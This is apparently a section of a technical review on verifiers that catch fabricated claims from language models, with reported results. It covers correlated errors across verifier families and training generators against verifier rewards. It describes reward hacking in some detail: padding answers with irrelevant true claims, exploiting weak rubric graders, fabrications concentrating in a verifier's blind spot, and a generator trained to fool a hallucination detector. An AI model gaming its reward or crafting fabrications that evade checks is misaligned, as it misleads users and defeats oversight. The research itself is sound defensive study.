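The results of Lu and colleagues suggest choosing a verifier from another family than the generator. Whether two verifiers should come from different families is a separate question. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same fixed claims and measured how often pairs accepted the same false one. If two verifiers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is:

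p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They measured this with two kinds of linear probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe is the usual trained classifier. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, instead compared the written verdicts of nine models from seven families on entailment problems. Both found somewhat lower correlations between families:

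| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Kohli, written verdicts | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The difference in correlation has little practical effect, and the verifiers' accuracy mattered more than their family. If two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Independent verifiers would both accept 4%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each verifier accepted only 15% of false claims, both would accept 6.8%. In the tests, changing families lowered joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with logistic ones.

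Kohli expresses the same problem as a number of effective votes. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, this is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they count as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli deliberately included many problems on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But on the problems where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 votes.

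Better models may share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

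Shared errors are less common in some tasks. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) had seven models check claims about court decisions. At least three models misjudged 8.5% of the claims, but all seven misjudged only eight claims, or 0.24%. On Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges misjudged 5.1% of problems. The legal result suggests that combining verifiers can help, although it counts wrongly flagged true claims as well as missed fabrications. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that overlap varies with the type of hallucination. Of the items that a decision model, GPT-6 Sol or both got wrong, the share that both got wrong was 13% for one type and 50% for another. The overlap was greatest on the types where decision models were weakest, which is where a second opinion would be most useful.

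Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without labels, by asking both verifiers about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both verifiers accept both statements, they must share an error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method showed that at least 2% to 11% of the claims that pairs of models jointly accepted were false, depending on the dataset. The true figures were 8% to 37%. The test misses cases where both verifiers consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, because these look the same as correct agreement.

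Han recommends changing the source of evidence or the kind of check, as well as the model family. A second verifier from another company adds little if it reads the same mistaken web page as the first.

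## What happens when a generator is trained to satisfy the verifier?

A check-and-revise loop doesn't change the generator, which keeps making the same kinds of error, so the loop has to run on every answer. A developer can instead train the generator on the verifier's verdicts. With reinforcement learning, a reward function scores several of the generator's answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Prasad and colleagues used probes to supply the reward, while others have used verifiers that read evidence.

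If a verifier is used only to filter output, readers see any kind of fabrication it misses as often as the generator writes it. If the verifier also supplies the reward during training, the generator is rewarded as much for those fabrications as for true claims, so training can make them more common. Raising the reward without achieving what the developers wanted is called reward hacking.

### Why precision alone is a poor reward

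The obvious reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, but it isn't enough on its own. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study that first appeared in 2025, explains that a model can get a perfect score by writing a single correct fact, which is far easier than writing fifty. If the reward also counts correct facts, a model could still score well by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Something similar happened in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model called him an immigration attorney, said that details were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

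Their reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μP

T is the number of claims that VeriScore finds in the answer, and F is the number that the evidence supports. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional supported claim add less than the one before. P is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and preference.

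Suppose one answer makes 9 claims, all supported, but has so little detail that the judge ranks it below the reference. Another makes 39 claims, 33 of them supported, and the judge ranks it above the reference.

| Weights | Thin answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only (λ = 0, μ = 0) | 9/10 = 0.900 | 33/40 = 0.825 |
| With preference (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) | 0.900 | 0.925 |
| With preference and detail (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 0.923 | 0.960 |

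Precision alone ranks the thin answer above the full one, and the preference bonus reverses that order. But the bonus is too small to prevent every way of gaming the score. An answer with 99 correct but irrelevant claims would score 0.99 without any bonus, more than the full answer's 0.925.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check one answer, which is too slow for training that scores every answer the model generates. The Meta team extracted claims from all the sentences in one batch, ran the searches simultaneously and verified the claims in parallel. This cut the time to under five seconds, using 32 GPUs for verification alone.

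They trained Llama 3.1 8B, first on its own most accurate answers and then with the reward. On six sets of open-ended questions, average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, with gains of 19 to 33 points on each set. The average answer had 10.8 unsupported claims instead of 22.1. The table shows what different rewards did to the same model, with GPT-4o judging which answers were better overall:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
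|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision wrote the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. It had padded them with correct general statements that had little to do with the question, and VeriScore alone would have ranked it first. The main results come from the version trained on precision and preference, without the detail term. Rewarding precision alone didn't reduce detail in this test, perhaps because the precision term already penalises very short answers by giving a single correct claim a score of only 0.5.

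The final evaluation used the original VeriScore, which runs on different language models from the fast version. This helps detect a model that has only learned the quirks of one implementation. But both versions follow the same procedure, and nobody checked the claims by hand, so errors common to both would go unnoticed.

### Paying only for answers without a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that partial credit encourages this kind of padding. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the evidence, and 0 otherwise. They collect up to ten web pages for each question before training. During training, a search selects the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer in one pass. The process runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore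 because it doesn't split the answer into claims.

This standard is more lenient than VeriScore's because a fabrication that the passages don't mention still earns the full reward, but it is also stricter because a single contradicted claim loses the whole reward. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time, and an answer with 40 claims only 13%. This favours short answers, and "I don't know" also earns the full reward of 1.

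To keep the model from saying as little as possible, training also penalises it for moving away from the original model. It maximises:

average reward − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In one test with β = 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, but β = 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001, so the right value may depend on the model. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

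These are the results for Qwen3-8B on long answers. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model judges overall quality:

| Reward | Wrong claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Language model's rating of quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made the model slightly less accurate. The binary reward reduced errors about as much as the VeriScore reward did, without the loss of quality. However, the paper mentions no preference bonus in its VeriScore reward, and Meta's results suggest adding one would have prevented much of that loss.

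After training with the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the dropped claims were wrong. On the trivia questions in PopQA, the model declined to answer 55% of the time. The published rates imply that wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, and right answers from 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased the facts.

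### Labelling the reliable steps

*Only Say What You Know* reports a test of both rewards with much smaller gains. The scores combine precision with coverage, using VeriScore's F1:

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
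| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The choice of measure doesn't explain why the binary reward did so little for Qwen3-8B. If 20 claims are expected per answer, VeriScore's F1 would rise from 0.35 to 0.51 on the biography counts above. In the new test, the score for Qwen3-8B's biographies rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. The effect of the binary reward may therefore depend heavily on the details of training.

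Calibration-aware generation, the paper's own method, works on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each step, and the step gets a label such as "reliable" or "unreliable" based on the share of its claims that the evidence supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to use only the reliable steps. The model trains on the labelled steps and rewritten answers, and learns to add the labels itself and leave out doubtful content. The two smallest Qwen models also learned from a stronger model's token probabilities for the text they wrote.

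This method had the highest score for every model. But VeriScore produced both the method's training labels and the final scores, so the scores weren't an independent test.

### Teaching a model to check its own answers

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, describe VeriFY, which trains a model to verify short answers inside its own reasoning. Each training example is a "trace" of a check. For the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", a trace might go as follows:

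1. The model gives a first answer, 1899.
2. A larger model writes a checking question, such as "Which world's fair did the Eiffel Tower open for?"
3. The model answers this question without seeing its first answer, and names the fair of 1889.
4. With the checking question and its answer in view, the model answers the original question again and gives 1889.
5. The larger model judges that the first and second answers disagree, so the trace ends with an abstention.

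If the two answers agree, the trace ends with that answer. In this example the model abstains even though its second answer is right, because the method uses disagreement as a sign of doubt, not to pick the better answer. The researchers keep a trace only if a correct first answer led to agreement or a wrong one led to disagreement. After training, the model writes the whole check itself, including the question and the judgment.

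Ordinary training on this trace would also teach the model to write "1899". VeriFY prevents this by masking the false stages:

loss = −Σ ln p(token), summed over the tokens in stages that contain no false answer

The model still has "1899" in its context while learning to write the later stages, but it is not rewarded for producing the date. A stricter version masks everything up to and including the last false stage.

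The table compares VeriFY, using the first kind of masking, with knowledge probing, which simply trains a model to decline questions that it previously got wrong. The numbers are per 100 questions from TriviaQA:

| Model | VeriFY: errors avoided | VeriFY: right answers lost | Knowledge probing: errors avoided | Knowledge probing: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.3 | 2.7 | 15.1 | 12.7 |
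| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4 | 6.2 | 24.3 | 14.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.3 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 9.7 |

VeriFY avoided nearly as many errors and kept far more right answers. But Llama still lost about one right answer for every error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if errors do more harm than abstentions. Masking helped mainly by preserving right answers. All four models gave more right answers with masking, but two also made more errors.

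The traces have to come from the model itself or a closely related one. Gemma 2 9B abstained on 16% of questions after training on its own traces, but on only 1.5% after training on traces from Qwen2.5 7B. Another model's traces show when that model was unsure, so they are little help in training a model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. The gains also shrank on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 44% of Gemma 2 9B's answers were still wrong, down from 56%.

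### Weak verifiers and growing exploitation

Padding exploits the fact that VeriScore wasn't designed to judge relevance. A model can also exploit a verifier's mistakes about the things it does judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how this develops during training. Its rubrics list criteria for a good answer to a medical or scientific question. These cover completeness, safety and style as well as facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about factuality verifiers.

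They trained Qwen2.5 7B against either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers but had no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier had newly begun to credit, and measured the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

| | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
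|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, gave more undeserved credit from the first measurement, and the amount grew during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained against gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end of training. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way.

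Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or matched the topic but not the exact claim. A factuality verifier could make any of these mistakes when it compares a claim with a document.

A stronger verifier did not protect factual accuracy. In medicine, the panel preferred the answers of the model trained against gpt-oss-120b for 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when it judged without one. Factual correctness fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and the panel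 members are themselves language models.

### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's error rate alone doesn't predict how much its errors will harm training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work in which verifier errors of up to 20% changed the final result by no more than one point. Random errors tend to average out over many answers. If a claim earns a reward of 1 when it passes, a verifier that passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones still gives true claims the higher average reward, 0.9 against 0.2. But if some fabrications always pass, they earn an average of 1, and the model gets the most reward by writing them.

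*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task where the true reward could be computed exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters had to name the features that led an access-control program to allow or block a request. One faulty verifier checked that the named features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize unnecessary ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. The score it received from the verifier reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. This verifier did harm in all ten repeat tests, although the amount varied widely. Random verifier errors only weakened the learning. The task doesn't involve facts about the world, but a factuality verifier that ignores irrelevant claims has much the same weakness.

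### Does training make fabrications harder to detect?

The penalised objective shows how training could reduce a verifier's recall. Its optimal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's average reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose 70% of a model's short answers are true, and each passes the verifier 90% of the time. Another 25% are fabrications that each pass 10% of the time, and the remaining 5% are fabrications that always pass.

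| | Before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 70% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Ordinary fabrications | 25% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| Fabrications in the blind spot | 5% | 16.3% | 34.5% |
| Verifier's recall | 75% | below 0.1% | almost 0 |

With β = 0.1, training nearly halves the share of fabrications, but the verifier catches almost none of those that remain. With β = 0.05, the model fabricates more than it did before training, yet its average reward is higher than with β = 0.1. Real training stops well short of this limit, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

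A direct test would compare an unchanged verifier's recall on human-labelled claims from a generator before and after training. None of the studies above reports such a test. The closest is *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), in which Yang, Liang and colleagues trained a generator to fool a detector. The generator reads a question with supporting passages and writes a false answer. The detector then judges the answer ten times, and the generator gets a higher reward the less often the detector catches it. An answer that the detector never catches gets no reward, because the detector could not learn from it.

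The reward also requires a sign that the answer is false, which can be either the absence of the correct answer or a name found in neither the question nor the passages. When Yang and colleagues removed this requirement, the generator wrote true answers, which a detector should not flag. They read ten answers from each version and found no fabrications without the requirement and nine with the full set of safeguards. The experiment shows that training a generator can expose a detector's weaknesses. But they measured how much the detector improved after retraining, not how far its recall had fallen beforehand. Their generator was also rewarded only for fabrications, whereas ordinary factuality training also rewards true answers.

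*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) offers less direct evidence. It found that the fabrications of larger models were harder to detect, but this concerns model size, not training against a verifier. There is also some evidence that training does more than fool the verifier. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward, wrong claims fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, as measured by a different procedure based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Tricks that worked only on the training verifier would not have produced that drop, although both verifiers could still miss some of the same errors.

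### Mixed rewards, separate evaluators and new verifiers

One defence is to combine rewards with different weaknesses, as Meta did with its preference bonus. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Baidu, combine a truth classifier with a checklist. They sample eight answers to each question from the original model and put the claims that Wikipedia supports on the checklist. During training, an answer earns credit for including these facts and not contradicting them, while the classifier scores all its claims without a search. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

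| Reward | Supported facts (FActScore) | Recall on LongWiki | Preferred to the original on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 0.66 | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 95.0% |
| Classifier only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 36.8% |
| Half checklist, half classifier | 61.2% | 0.68 | 94.6% |

Training with the classifier alone gave the most accurate answers but made them much less complete. The mixture kept more than half of the gain in accuracy without that loss. But a mixture cannot correct an error that all its parts accept, and the checklist can contain only facts that the original model already produced.

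Training also needs an evaluator that plays no part in the reward, partly to show when to stop. In the weak-verifier runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end, while the panel's scores peaked midway. The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. This gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, it stopped narrowing around when the panel's scores peaked.

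A developer can also retrain the verifier as the generator changes. Yang and colleagues alternate between training the generator and training the verifier on the generator's latest fabrications, mixed with faithful answers. Over two rounds, the verifier's average macro F1 on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact rose from 82.5 to 84.4. When the fabrications came from an unchanged generator, it reached 83.3 after the first round but fell to 73.6 after the second. The new labels have to come from a source other than the old verifier, which would label the fabrications it misses as faithful. Yang and colleagues could use questions with known answers, but for open-ended questions someone has to check the generator's new claims against evidence in each round.
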